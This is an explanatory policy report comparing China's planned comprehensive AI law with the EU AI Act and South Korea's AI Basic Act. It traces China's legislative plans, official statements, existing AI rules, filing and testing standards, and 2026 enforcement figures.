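# China's planned AI law compared with the EU AI Act and South Korea's AI Basic Act

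## Three ways of legislating for AI

A comprehensive AI law is a single statute that sets general rules for artificial intelligence across sectors, applying the same definitions and duties to hospitals, banks and chatbot makers. The European Union adopted one in 2024, the AI Act, which Chee (2026), in *What are the emerging regulations to rein in AI harms?*, describes as the world's first. South Korea followed with its AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026. China has not passed one, but in May 2026 its cabinet, the State Council, promised to speed up "comprehensive legislation for the healthy development of artificial intelligence", as translated in China IP Law Update's *China State Council's 2026 Legislative Work Plan*. "Healthy development" (健康发展) is the official Chinese phrase for growth within limits set by the state.

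Governments can regulate AI without a comprehensive AI law. China currently does so through what Chee describes as a mix of binding rules, targeted measures and non-binding technical standards. These include a cybersecurity law, interim measures on generative AI, a labelling duty and safeguards for AI companions. Singapore relies on voluntary frameworks and sector-specific rules. The United States has no comprehensive federal law. Colorado passed a broad state law in 2024, then replaced it with a narrower one that uses the term "automated decision-making technology" instead of "high-risk AI systems".

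The main argument for a single statute is coherence. Companies find their duties in one place, and regulators share one set of definitions. But those definitions must fit very different products, and a parliament usually takes longer to amend a statute than a ministry takes to amend a rule. The EU's experience lends this concern some support. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that in July 2026 EU legislators amended the AI Act before its heaviest duties had begun to apply, and moved many of their deadlines to 2027 and 2028.

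### Risk grades, promotion and approval before launch

One technique legislators can use within a statute is risk-based regulation, which sets stricter duties for uses of AI that could cause more harm. They sort uses into classes and attach duties to each, and a company works out which class its product belongs to. Under the EU Act, a spam filter carries no specific duties, while a tool that sorts job applicants' CVs is "high-risk". Chee writes that such a tool will have to keep activity logs and meet standards of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity from late 2027. The Korean Act has a comparable category, high-impact AI, for systems that may significantly affect life, safety or basic rights in listed fields.

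Classifying AI systems by risk spares most software from heavy rules, but the classification is difficult. The same language model can draft advertisements or rank job applicants, so the risk class has to depend on the use, and the developer may not know all the ways its customers use the model. A list of dangerous uses also becomes outdated, because its drafters could include only the uses they foresaw.

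A law that promotes an industry places duties on the government rather than on companies. It requires ministries to draw up plans for the sector, fund research, open up data and computing power, or train workers. South Korea's Act contains many such duties, but they rarely carry a penalty. A regulator can fine a company that ignores a safety duty, whereas a ministry that builds too few data centres answers at most to parliament. The budget behind a promotion clause therefore matters more to developers than its wording.

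Requiring registration or approval before launch lets the regulator decide before any harm occurs. Chee explains that in China, services must register before they open to the public if regulators think they could shape public opinion or mobilise society. Under a pure registration scheme, a company submits its details and can then launch, whereas an approval scheme makes it wait for permission. Although China calls its process filing (备案), for public generative AI services it works in practice as approval, because the office that receives the form can hold up the launch.

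The EU also requires a conformity assessment, a check that a high-risk system meets the law before anyone sells or uses it. The provider, meaning the firm that develops the system or puts it on the market, often carries out this check itself, and in other cases an outside body does. Both conformity assessment and state approval take place before launch, but under the EU's method many high-risk systems don't need an official's permission.

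One law can combine all of these techniques, as the EU's 2026 amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, does. According to CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force*, it expands the enforcement powers of the AI Office, the European Commission's AI regulator, and creates new regulatory sandboxes, supervised schemes in which firms test products with guidance or relief from some rules. It also bans two more practices, according to Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI*. The Korean Act likewise combines support for industry with duties for high-impact AI. The labels "risk" for the EU, "promotion" for Korea and "approval" for China therefore describe emphasis at best.

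### How a rule becomes binding

In China, what a rule can do depends a great deal on its rank. The *Legislation Law of the People's Republic of China* (2023) of the National People's Congress (NPC), the national legislature, places laws directly below the constitution. The NPC passes the basic laws, and its Standing Committee, which meets through the year, passes most others. The State Council's administrative regulations, which the premier signs, rank next, followed by departmental rules, which ministries and agencies issue on their own authority. Where two levels conflict, the higher one prevails, and the State Council can annul a ministry's rule that it finds inappropriate.

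Departmental rules must also implement a law or a State Council regulation, decision or order. Without that basis, a ministry may not use them to reduce the rights of citizens or companies, add to their obligations, or expand its own powers. Only a law can create crimes or provide for restrictions on personal freedom. A regulator that wants to impose a new duty on AI developers therefore has to find a basis for it in a higher-ranking text, which may have been written for data or network security. An AI law would provide that basis directly. By default, existing rules would remain in force except where they conflicted with it.

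Lawmaking in China is fairly slow, and much of it is closed to outsiders. Under the National People's Congress's procedure, the Standing Committee generally votes on a bill after discussing it at three meetings. It can vote after two if there is broad consensus, or after one in an emergency or for a narrow bill on which the parties largely agree. A bill passes with a simple majority of all members, and the president then promulgates the law. Once a bill has come before a meeting, the Standing Committee must publish the draft for at least 30 days of public comment, unless its leaders decide otherwise. No equivalent requirement covers the earlier drafting stage, so the absence of a public draft is weak evidence about what officials may already have written.

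In China, legislative plans come before a bill. The Standing Committee and the State Council each publish one annually, and the State Council must coordinate its plan with the legislature's. The plans list priorities. A company does not break the law by acting against them, and the bodies that write them can change them. The form of publication reflects this. In its gazette of 20 May 2026, the State Council (2026) printed a regulation on administrative appeals as a numbered decree and its legislative plan as a circular from its General Office.

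The State Council's plan does have some binding force inside the government. Revised procedural rules that took effect on 1 July 2026 require drafting departments to carry it out strictly, as a Ministry of Justice official explained in an interview reported by Zhang (2026). But those rules govern how administrative regulations are made, and they give outsiders no way to enforce the promise of an AI law.

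A bill's position in a legislative plan helps predict when lawmakers will review it. The NPC Standing Committee's legislative plan for 2026, *全国人大常委会2026年度立法工作计划* (2026), lists 15 bills for continued review and 19 for a first review. It places AI legislation in a separate group of preparatory projects, which the relevant bodies are to research and draft and the committee will take up as circumstances allow. According to NPC Observer's *Previewing the NPC Standing Committee's 2024 Legislative and Oversight Agenda* (2024), such projects most likely will not reach the legislature in the year the plan covers.

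The Standing Committee's actions in 2026 fit that reading so far. On 6 November it adopted new laws on cross-border corruption, public-interest litigation by prosecutors and Antarctic activities, along with a revised Water Law, according to Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026). All four had been on the plan's active lists. The committee passed no domestic AI law that day, and its only AI item was the ratification of an agreement to set up a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization. It could still take up an AI law, because the plan lets it add bills that the Communist Party's central leadership wants.

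The EU AI Act is a regulation, which under the treaty text published by the European Union (2012) is "binding in its entirety and directly applicable in all Member States". The alternative was a directive, which, as EUR-Lex's *EU legal instruments* explains, binds countries to a result but leaves them to write their own laws to reach it. A regulation spares companies 27 national versions of the same rule. National governments still designate authorities that share enforcement with the AI Office.

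EU law also separates the day a regulation enters into force from the days its duties start to apply. The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024 and its amendments on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. The Act's transparency duties apply from 2 August 2026, according to Cobalt's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, and Abreu Advogados give 2 December 2026 for the two new bans. An AI system can therefore fall under a law that is fully in force even though the duties in the law's strictest chapter will not apply for another year or more.

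In South Korea, the National Assembly passes an Act, and the president then issues an enforcement decree to fill in what the Act leaves open. For example, the AI Basic Act places safety duties on the most capable systems, identified by training compute (the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model), but it leaves the threshold, and therefore which systems are covered, to the decree. The government can later change the threshold without a new vote in the Assembly, which makes the law quicker to adapt and gives the executive more say over its scope. The Ministry of Science and ICT (MSIT), which administers the Act, also issues guidelines explaining how it interprets the rules. These do not ordinarily bind courts, though a cautious company will follow them anyway. The EU has similar instruments. Cobalt mentions Commission guidelines and a voluntary code on marking AI-generated content.

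### The position in December 2026

| | Instrument | Legal status | Main regulator | In force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | Planned comprehensive AI law; separate rules for now | Law: announced, no official text. Existing rules: binding | Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) for existing rules; none yet named for the planned law | Law: no date. Existing rules: various dates |
| European Union | AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689), amended by Regulation 2026/1744 | Enacted; duties apply in stages | AI Office and national authorities | 1 August 2024; amendments 27 July 2026 |
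| South Korea | AI Basic Act, with enforcement decree | Enacted | MSIT | 22 January 2026 |

China's planned AI law has no official text, so nobody outside the drafting process can compare its clauses with those of the EU AI Act and South Korea's AI Basic Act. Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026) reported on 4 November that China still had no dedicated national AI statute. The day before, Wang Ruomeng, an official at the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), China's economic planning body, had promised faster work on "foundational, comprehensive" AI legislation.

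Three kinds of evidence are available instead, and they support different claims. The wording of plans and officials' statements shows what the government says it wants, but commits it to little. The rules already in force show what Chinese regulators can demand today. They are the fairest comparison with the EU and Korean statutes, although a new law could change them. Complete drafts written by scholars show which designs Chinese experts think are workable. These drafts may have some influence, since the Legislation Law allows official drafters to bring in experts or commission institutions to write a text. But a university team cannot itself put a bill before the Standing Committee, so a clause that appears only in a scholars' draft is a proposal, even if its language sounds official.

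### What to ask of each system

Despite this unevenness, the systems can be compared on three questions. One is which harms each system guards against. The answers overlap less than the shared word "safety" suggests. According to Chee, the EU's high-risk category concerns serious risks to health, safety or fundamental rights. China's list of prohibited AI content includes material that endangers national security and interests or spreads ethnic discrimination, terrorism, pornography or false information. Both systems require labels on AI-generated content, so systems with quite different ideas of harm can impose similar duties.

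The systems can also be compared by how they help and burden developers. Support can include money, data, computing power, regulatory sandboxes and legal certainty, which is useful to a firm deciding whether to launch. Postponing a duty also benefits developers, even when it isn't described as support. Burdens can outweigh such benefits, and a subsidy may not make up for months of waiting for permission.

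The last point of comparison is the powers the state gains, such as demanding information, delaying a launch, ordering a product off the market and imposing fines. It matters who holds each power, under what conditions they may use it, and whether a company or an affected person can challenge the decision before an independent reviewer.

A single measure often falls under all three categories. China's filing requirement is meant to keep prohibited content from the public, but it also takes developers time and lets a regulator influence which services exist. An assessment that considered only one of these aspects could mistake filing for purely a safety measure or purely a means of control.

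## China's 2026 plan for a comprehensive AI law

In one clause of the plan it published on 11 May 2026, the State Council promised to accelerate comprehensive AI legislation. In the same sentence, as translated in National Law Review's *China's 2026 Legislative Work Plan* (2026), it says it also wants better legislation on the most important uses of AI and on "common elements", the inputs and safeguards that most AI products share. These are data, computing power, algorithms, property rights, network security and supply-chain security.

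In a State Council plan, "legislation" (立法) covers both bills for the NPC and administrative regulations, which need no vote in the legislature. The plan therefore doesn't commit the government to a separate statute for each item. Rules on computing power could end up in a regulation while the general rules go into a law.

The meaning of "property rights" (产权) here is also unclear. National Law Review's translation has "intellectual property rights", whereas MLex's *China State Council puts AI, cybersecurity legislation on 2026 agenda* (2026) has "data property rights". The Chinese term could mean either. A rule on intellectual property could settle whether developers may train models on copyrighted books, and a rule on data property could settle who may sell a dataset.

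### Absent from the lists of bills

After the opening text, the State Council lists 14 draft laws it intends to submit to the NPC Standing Committee and names the bodies drafting each one. It also lists 28 draft laws in preparation, including a Telecommunications Law and a law on cybercrime, without naming their drafters. Neither list contains an AI law, and none of the 24 numbered administrative regulations has AI in its title. The closest is a revision of the measures on internet information services, which the State Council assigned to the CAC (the internet regulator) and two ministries.

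The State Council has promised to speed up work on a comprehensive AI law but has not publicly assigned anyone to draft it. It may have done so privately, since its published plan for the previous year, *国务院办公厅关于印发《国务院2025年度立法工作计划》的通知* (2025), is marked as abridged.

The 2026 plan also allows for bills it does not list. Its last section covers projects urgently needed to "develop new productive forces" or safeguard national security, and anything else that the Communist Party's Central Committee or the State Council assigns. The equivalent section of the 2025 plan did not mention new productive forces, the official term for growth driven by advanced technology. AI fits that description, and the Legal Daily article *把鼓励创新支持发展摆在突出位置* (Chen, 2026) calls AI an important engine for developing these forces.

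In 2025, the government enacted four measures that were not in that year's plan, including a visa for young foreign scientists and engineers, according to the law firm ADVANT Nctm's *China's 2026 legislative work plan* (2026). But all four were administrative regulations or amendments to them, and a major new statute would be a much bigger departure. A place on the list is no guarantee either, since five of the 16 draft laws that the State Council planned to submit in 2025 were on its list again in 2026.

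The Standing Committee published its own 2026 plan on the same day. The plan names most of its preparatory projects by title, such as a Pharmacists Law, but lists AI only as one of several areas for "legislative projects", alongside the tax system, support for agriculture and online violence. The committee wants the drafting done without delay but will deliberate only "as circumstances permit" (视情安排审议), so the plan gives no date for a vote. It also does not specify whether the result will be one AI law or several.

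The committee used neither "comprehensive" nor "accelerate". This may not mean it disagreed with the cabinet, because a cabinet can promise faster drafting without knowing when a draft will be ready for a vote.

Projects listed as preparatory can become law quickly or stay on the list for years. The Antarctic law was still a preparatory project in the Standing Committee's 2025 plan, which the committee's leaders finalised in April 2025. The committee adopted the law about 18 months later, on 6 November 2026. The Telecommunications Law has been a preparatory project in every annual plan from 2023 to 2026.

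The closest parallel to the AI law is the comprehensive finance law. The committee's 2024 plan listed both only as topics for research, in the same passage. AI is still at that stage, but by 2025 the finance law had a title and a place among the bills for first review. The government published a consultation draft of it on 20 March 2026, according to ADVANT Nctm, and the 2026 plan still lists the bill for first review. The finance law thus took about two years to go from a research topic to a public draft, with four agencies assigned to it.

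### From a named draft to "healthy development"

The State Council's earlier plans mentioned an AI law more explicitly. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Announced State Council Legislative Work Plan 2023* (2023), the State Council released a plan on 6 June 2023 that included preparing a draft Artificial Intelligence Law for the Standing Committee. Caixin's *China Puts Drafting AI Law on National Legislative Agenda* (2023) linked the listing to an effort to regulate AI-generated content while promoting innovation.

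The State Council put the AI law among the drafts it was preparing, a group with no deadline. The Standing Committee did not include the law in its 2023 plan. NPC Observer's *China's National Legislature Releases 2023 Legislative Plan* (2023) lists ten new laws among the committee's lower-priority projects, none of them on AI. Some coverage made the law sound closer than it was. Global Times' *Draft AI law to be reviewed by China's top legislature* (2023) reported that the State Council would submit a draft for review that year.

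The phrase "healthy development" entered the legislature's plans for AI in September 2023, when the Standing Committee released its programme for the five-year term ending in 2028. None of the programme's 130 numbered projects is an AI law, according to the translation by NPC Observer (2023). But a closing paragraph in the top category allows the committee to take up unlisted bills that carry out Party decisions, for purposes including scientific and technological innovation and "the healthy development of artificial intelligence".

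In 2023, the Standing Committee placed "data ownership and internet governance" in its lowest category, for subjects where the conditions for a law were not yet fully met. Less than three years later, the State Council wanted faster legislation on data and property rights. Either the conditions have become much better or the government has become less willing to wait for them.

The lawyer Wininger (2024) reported in *China's State Council Releases 2024 Legislative Work Plan* that the State Council had again listed a draft Artificial Intelligence Law as in preparation in May 2024. The Standing Committee referred that month to projects on AI's healthy development, presumably meaning the same law.

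A year later, the State Council dropped the named AI law from its plan. The 2025 plan lists 25 draft laws in preparation. In place of the AI law, it has a single line, in the legislature's wording, about advancing legislative work on the healthy development of AI. Trivium China's *Still no timeline for an AI Law* (2025) concluded that the law "did not advance on the priority ladder", but this understates the change, because the law had been removed from the list.

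| Year | State Council | NPC Standing Committee |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Draft AI Law in preparation | No AI law in the annual plan; "healthy development" of AI in the five-year plan |
| 2024 | Draft AI Law in preparation | Preparatory projects on "healthy development" of AI |
| 2025 | No draft AI Law; will "advance" legislation on "healthy development" | Same AI wording as in 2024 |
| 2026 | No draft AI Law; will "accelerate" "comprehensive" legislation on "healthy development" | Same AI wording as in 2024 |

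The legal guide publisher Chambers describes a shift away from a standalone AI law and towards promoting AI's healthy development within the existing legal system. That description fits the 2025 plan well but the 2026 plan less well, because "comprehensive" suggests a general statute again. The State Council has revived that ambition but has not restored the named draft, and the Standing Committee's wording on AI has not changed in three years. The case for treating the May 2026 plan as a breakthrough therefore rests on two words from the State Council.

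Government publicity gave the law little prominence. Xinhua's *China outlines legislative priorities for 2026* (2026), a short summary of both plans on the State Council's English website, mentions road traffic, teachers and childcare but not AI.

### Official statements in 2026

In its work report to the full NPC on 9 March 2026, the Standing Committee promised more research on legislation for AI and other fields, according to Global Times (2026). Xu Anbiao, a member of the committee, told the newspaper that AI legislation was difficult everywhere and had to balance regulation with protection. At the same annual session, the justice minister, He Rong, said that research on AI legislation would speed up in 2026, Caixin reported.

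The vice justice minister, Wu Zeng, went slightly further on 27 May, after the release of the two plans. According to China Central Television (2026), Wu said the government would speed up "studying and advancing" comprehensive legislation for AI's healthy development. The State Council's sentence does not include the word "studying". Wu may have been speaking loosely, but the word fits a project that still lacks a public draft.

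On 31 July, NDRC spokesperson Jiang Yi held a press conference that the technology site IThome (2026) covered under a headline about speeding up the "Artificial Intelligence Law" (人工智能法). The report is weak evidence that the NDRC has settled on a title, because this one appears only in the headline. The title had been missing from the State Council's plans since 2024, so its return would have been significant. In the article, Jiang talks about combining development with security so that AI advances both fast and steadily. Jiang also promised systems for risk monitoring, early warning and emergency response, as well as a response to AI's effects on jobs.

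The statement of 3 November is firmer. Wang Ruomeng, the NDRC official who promised faster work on "foundational, comprehensive" legislation, described that legislation as the "four beams and eight pillars" of an AI legal system, a common Chinese phrase for a supporting structure. The NDRC would first take stock of China's experience in governing AI. It also wanted faster legislation on data, computing power, algorithms and key uses, plus safety standards and ethical norms covering the whole life of an AI system. The wording is close to the State Council's sentence from May, with "foundational" added. A foundational law would normally set principles and divide up powers, and leave much of the detail to other rules.

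Over eight months, officials moved from promising research to outlining a legal system, but none of them gave a date, named a drafting body or set out a clause. The Justice Ministry's involvement was unsurprising because it coordinates the government's legislative work. The NDRC, which plans the economy, also spoke, but none of these statements came from the CAC, the main regulator of online AI services. If the NDRC leads the drafting, the law may lean towards industrial policy, but press conferences are weak evidence of who is drafting it. The NPC's own committees can also draft laws, as they are doing for several projects in the five-year programme.

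### Promotion first, or growth under state direction

"Healthy development" might mean that the law should mainly help the industry grow, or that the state should steer and limit that growth. A law written for the second purpose would give regulators more power over companies.

The phrase often appears next to industrial and scientific goals, which favours the promotional reading. The Standing Committee paired it with technological innovation in 2023. The State Council put its 2025 line at the end of a paragraph on science, education and culture, and Wu listed the AI legislation under promoting innovation. The State Council's AI Plus initiative, which encourages almost every industry to adopt AI, also supports this reading.

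Wang Hongyu, who directs the research office of the Standing Committee's Legislative Affairs Commission, gave this reading its strongest support in a speech in July 2024. According to the newsletter Geopolitechs (2024), Wang argued that failing to develop AI was the greatest insecurity, and that too much concern for safety could slow the technology and cause China to lose its competitive position. Wang cited Britain's Red Flag Act of 1865, which restricted early motor vehicles, as an example of a law holding back an industry. The speech carries more weight than a scholar's opinion because, as Geopolitechs points out, the commission would have had to approve it.

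Binding rules, though, combine the phrase "healthy development" with controls. The first article of the 2023 interim measures on generative AI lists healthy development as a purpose alongside regulated use, national security and the public interest, and the measures impose duties on companies that offer generative AI services. In October 2025 Wang Xiang, a spokesman for the Legislative Affairs Commission, used a similar phrase about a revision of the Cybersecurity Law. The revision was meant to promote AI's "healthy and orderly development" and deal with the new problems AI creates online (Cao, 2025, *China plans to revise Cybersecurity Law to address challenges imposed by AI*).

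The Standing Committee's annual plans also list AI's healthy development beside internet governance in 2024, illegal online conduct in 2025 and online violence in 2026. This placement may suggest that the legislature does not see the AI project purely as support for industry, though the items may be grouped only because they all concern technology. ADVANT Nctm finds that the 2026 plan adds "high-level security" to the previous year's emphasis on high-quality development.

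Growth under state direction fits this evidence better because it also covers the promotional uses. The Chinese state has long promoted AI by directing its development. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes how, from 2017, the leadership saw state-directed AI development as a way to help close the technological gap with the United States. The emphasis has shifted, and Wang Hongyu's speech suggests that by 2024 at least some legislative officials worried more about slow growth than about weak controls. The phrase doesn't indicate how to resolve a conflict, such as when the industry wants to launch a model that a regulator thinks is politically risky.

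In a July 2026 interview with Legal Daily, Zhi Zhenfeng, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences' Institute of Law, called for legislation to give innovation a prominent place. Zhi's proposals included state support for basic research, intellectual property protection, regulatory sandboxes and tolerance for honest mistakes. Zhi also proposed raising the requirements for algorithm filing, transparency and safety assessment from departmental rules to a higher legal rank, to give them more authority. The same law could therefore give a company access to a regulatory sandbox and strengthen its filing duty.

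Dai Xin, vice dean of Peking University's law school, instead suggested that the law set minimum safety standards and leave companies that meet them some room for trial and error. Dai also suggested including social protections, partly because the industry needs the public's trust. On this view, controls help AI to grow. That is plausible for controls on fraud or discrimination, since users who are harmed may stop using the product, but less so for controls on political content, which may not increase users' trust.

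### The dispute over timing

Zhi argued for making sectoral rules first and passing a unified law when conditions are ripe. China has become good at short, targeted rules, known as "small, fast and nimble" legislation (小快灵), and Zhi credited this approach with addressing problems in algorithms, generative AI and facial recognition. AI products also differ so much between industries that a law covering all of them may end up containing only empty principles. National lawmakers can also learn what works from court cases, local laws and pilot schemes before they commit themselves.

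For Zhi, the right time for a unified law depends on how well lawmakers understand how AI develops, how industries use it, and how the current rules perform. These criteria are sensible, but none comes with a test for whether it has been met. Because the technology changes every few months, lawmakers could end up waiting indefinitely. Zhi outlined priorities for the next three to five years, including data, filing, liability and international governance, but set no date for the law.

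The approach has official backing. In the 2024 speech, Wang Hongyu proposed first interpreting existing laws flexibly, for instance on whether developers may use copyrighted works to train models. Local governments or the State Council could then make rules for particular uses, as they had for connected vehicles. Small laws and amendments would deal with urgent problems that remained, and general AI legislation would cover only basic issues common to the whole field. Geopolitechs inferred that China would not enact an AI law for at least two to three years, and more than two years later, China still has not enacted one.

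A contributor to DigiChina's *Forum* on technology in China's 15th Five-Year Plan says the Chinese government often delays sweeping intervention until problems are highly visible and politically important. The contributor credits this tolerance with helping the early internet economy, and sees a similar approach to generative AI. But regulation can then arrive abruptly and frighten investors, as it did in the earlier crackdown on technology companies. Passing an AI law before problems build up might spare companies some of that shock, if regulators followed it.

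Another argument for passing the law sooner is the pace of AI development. Global Times reported in June 2023 that legal and AI experts thought a law was urgently needed because this pace was unprecedented. Rapid development makes unregulated harms more likely, but it also makes a statute go out of date sooner. In June 2025 the Standing Committee announced a motion for an AI law that would support innovation through state funding and favourable financial policies (Digital Policy Alert, *National People's Congress announced motion for development of Artificial Intelligence Law*, 2025). For the motion's supporters, delaying the law would therefore delay help for the industry as well as regulation.

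Driverless cars are a good test of the sectoral route. The DigiChina contributor calls them the clearest case of an innovation that cannot proceed until the government acts, because existing law did not anticipate fully driverless vehicles on public roads. According to ADVANT Nctm, the Road Traffic Safety Law assumes a human driver who holds a licence and collects penalty points. An amendment could fix this without a general AI law, which supports Zhi's argument. But sectoral legislation can be slow. The amendment was a preparatory project in 2024, then was listed for first review in 2025 and again in 2026.

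Zhi's own list of gaps also supports passing a law earlier. Zhi wanted lawmakers to clarify how data may circulate, how intellectual property rules apply to AI, and how developers, providers and users share liability. Because these problems arise in medicine, finance and entertainment, ministries can't solve all of them within their own sectors. A general statute could set common rules.

The State Council calls for both the comprehensive law and the narrower measures. One way to do both would be to adopt the kind of framework law Dai favours, which would identify the values everyone in the industry must consider and settle who decides each question and by what procedure. Lawmakers could write such a law without first understanding every use of AI, which would remove much of Zhi's reason for waiting. Companies would gain less from it, because ministries would still write most of the duties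 that determine what companies can launch and at what cost.

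## The Chinese AI rules already in force

Companies that offer AI to the Chinese public already have many of the duties one would expect in a national AI law. Most come from departmental rules that the CAC and other agencies have issued since 2022. A comprehensive law could incorporate these rules, give them higher legal status or leave them unchanged.

### Whom the rules bind

| Rule | In force | Who is covered | Main duties | Penalty |
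|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation algorithm provisions | March 2022 | Online services that use algorithms to rank, push, filter or generate content, or to schedule work | Let users switch off personalisation; avoid unfair price differences; file influential algorithms | Warning; fine of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan in serious cases or if the firm won't correct the problem |
| Deep synthesis provisions | January 2023 | Providers, technology suppliers and users of tools that create or alter media | Verify users' identities; screen inputs and outputs; label content | As other laws provide |
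| Interim measures on generative AI | August 2023 | Providers of services open to the public in mainland China | Use lawful training data; pass a security assessment and file; deal with illegal output | As other laws provide; otherwise a warning, an order to correct or suspension |
| Science and technology ethics review measures | December 2023 | Universities, research institutes, hospitals and companies | Obtain a committee's approval before sensitive research | As other laws provide, plus sanctions from supervising bodies |
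| Labelling measures | September 2025 | AI providers, platforms, app stores and users | Mark AI-generated content visibly and in the file's metadata | As other laws and rules provide |
| AI article of the Cybersecurity Law | January 2026 | The state | Support AI research and infrastructure; monitor risks | None of its own |

The 2022 rules on recommendation algorithms cover news feeds, shopping apps and delivery platforms. If a service could shape public opinion or mobilise society, its provider must file the algorithm within ten working days of launch. The maximum fine is about $15,000, a small sum for a large platform. Regulators can also stop the service from updating its content, which would cost far more.

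"Deep synthesis" is the official term for technology that generates or alters text, images, sound or video, including face swaps and cloned voices. Under the 2023 rules, a company that only supplies the technology must still manage its training data, and app stores must check that deep synthesis apps have completed their filings. Providers of tools that edit faces or voices must prompt users to get the consent of the person shown or heard.

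The labelling measures require one label that people can see or hear and another in the file's metadata. *China's CAC Moves to Active AI Enforcement in 2026* (Mills, 2026) reports that visible labels must remain when a user downloads or exports the content, and that platforms must check for hidden labels and flag suspected AI content. There is little evidence of the measures' effect. Procuratorate Daily's *破解AI治理难题，立法该如何发力？* (2026) cites an unnamed university's survey, in which users' tendency to question content of unknown origin rose by nearly 40% after the policy began. The survey team also helped trace one piece of fake news across borders in 12 hours, compared with an earlier average of 72 hours. But the newspaper also found that many short videos, posts and livestreams still carry no label.

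The ethics rules cover laboratory research, which the generative AI measures mostly do not. An institution doing sensitive research must set up an ethics committee and get its approval before a project begins. Outside experts must then conduct a second review of certain AI projects, including those developing systems that can mobilise public opinion or highly autonomous decision systems that could endanger safety or health.

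The new article of the Cybersecurity Law commits the state to supporting AI research, building up training data and computing power, improving ethical norms and strengthening safety supervision. It gives companies no specific duties, but ministries may cite it as the legal basis for new departmental rules. It is debatable whether a general promise of supervision is enough to support such rules.

The same revision raised the maximum fine for serious violations of the Cybersecurity Law to 10 million yuan, about $1.5 million, as Mills reports. AI companies can face that fine if they breach the law's ordinary duties, such as stopping prohibited content from spreading, so a rule with no fines of its own can still be expensive to break.

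### Which services escape

The 2023 interim measures cover chatbots and other services that generate text, images, audio, video or other content for the public in mainland China. They exclude companies, universities and research bodies that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public there. A bank can therefore build an assistant for its own staff without filing it, and a laboratory can train a very capable model and test it internally.

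The exemption depends on who can use the system, regardless of how capable it is. That makes sense if the main worry is what the public reads, but it leaves a larger gap in the oversight of dangerous models that developers keep in-house. Ethics review and the laws on data and personal information still apply to those models.

The measures also exempt Chinese companies that serve only foreign users. They cover any foreign company whose chatbot is available in mainland China, and the CAC can ask other agencies to block the service if it breaks the rules.

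Public services have to file only if they meet the public-opinion test, which is broad enough to include almost any chatbot that discusses current affairs. The provider of a narrow tool, such as one that removes the background from product photographs, can argue more easily that the test doesn't cover it, but the regulator decides whether it does.

### Testing the data and the model

The company must next check its training data. The interim measures require lawful sources, respect for intellectual property and, where the law requires it, consent for the use of personal information. A national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, sets out the details. It took effect in November 2025 and kept the main thresholds of a technical document from 2024. The "T" marks the standard as recommended, but in practice a company has to show that it meets the standard when it files, which makes it close to compulsory.

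The standard lists 31 risks. Some are political, such as inciting subversion or damaging the country's image, and others concern discrimination, commercial wrongdoing, violations of personal rights and unreliable answers. The developer samples each source before collecting data from it, and must not use the source if more than 5% of the material is illegal or harmful. The finished dataset and the model then go through the tests below.

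| What the company tests | Minimum sample | Required result |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, checked by people | 4,000 items | At least 96% acceptable |
| Training data, checked by software | 10% of the data | At least 98% acceptable |
| Answers to questions covering the 31 risks | 1,000 questions from a bank of 2,000 | At least 90% acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 from a bank of 500 | At least 95% refused |
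| Questions the model should answer | 300 from a bank of 500 | At most 5% refused |

The last test prevents developers from passing the others by having a model decline every question about politics, history or religion. The bank of questions that the model should answer includes these subjects, and a model that refused 16 out of 300 would fail. Developers therefore have to train the model to give acceptable answers on sensitive subjects, which is harder than blocking them.

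These pass rates are inexact because the company, or an outside assessor it hires, writes the questions and judges the answers, and easier questions produce a higher score. To compensate, regulators put their own questions to the model during the filing process. Even with a 90% pass rate, a service with millions of users could give many bad answers, so the company also needs filters after launch.

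### Filing, labelling and monitoring

The company submits its security assessment to its provincial cyberspace office, along with its user agreement, test questions, data annotation rules and list of blocked keywords. The provincial office examines the application and passes it to the CAC in Beijing. The company may also have to file its algorithm in a separate procedure under the 2022 rules.

A business that builds an app on someone else's filed model has an easier route than national filing. It registers (登记) with the local office, according to the CAC's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). Once online, the app must display the model's name and its filing or registration number, either prominently or on its product page. Users and app stores can then check whether a service went through the process.

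At launch, the provider has to attach both kinds of label to the system's output. It can leave out the visible label if a user asks, provided that the user agreement makes the user responsible for labelling and the provider keeps a record for at least six months. This exception helps film studios and advertisers, but it also makes the people with the most reason to omit the visible label responsible for adding it.

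The duties continue after launch. If the service generates illegal content, the provider must stop generating it, remove it, correct the model through further training or other means, and report to the regulator. The provider must also handle complaints and act against users who break the law. The standard recommends updating the blocked keywords every week and the test questions every month. Providers of human-like companion chatbots have had further duties since July 2026.

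### What the filing figures show

By 31 October 2026, 1,245 generative AI services had completed national filing and 955 apps had completed local registration, according to the CAC. In February the number of filed services was 796, according to *AI Regulation China Sets 24 Civil Liability Rules* (Mills, 2026). The newest group includes three services that run on phones and one human-like companion.

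Registrations have grown much faster than national filings. Yicai's *国家网信办：截至6月30日累计有988款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026) reported 120 national filings in May and June, and the number rose to 133 in September and October. Registrations more than tripled over the same period, from 68 to 224. For July and August, Yicai's *国家网信办：7月至8月新增124款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026) reported 124 filings and 133 registrations.

One explanation is that few companies can afford to train their own model, while many can build on an existing one. Another is that the CAC can process only about 60 filings a month. The figures are consistent with both because they count only completed filings. They omit refusals, withdrawals and waiting times, and waiting times would matter most to a founder deciding whether to enter the market.

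### Enforcement in 2026

The CAC's main enforcement effort of the year was a campaign against the misuse of AI, which began in April as part of its long-running "Qinglang" (清朗, "clear and bright") series. The first phase targeted weak safety filters, missing labels, companies that had not filed their models, and "data poisoning" (planting false material to influence what models learn). Authorities took action against more than 14,000 AI products, including websites, apps and agents, according to the CAC's *中央网信办深入开展“清朗·整治AI应用乱象”专项行动第一阶段工作* (2026). They also removed over six million pieces of content and nine open datasets.

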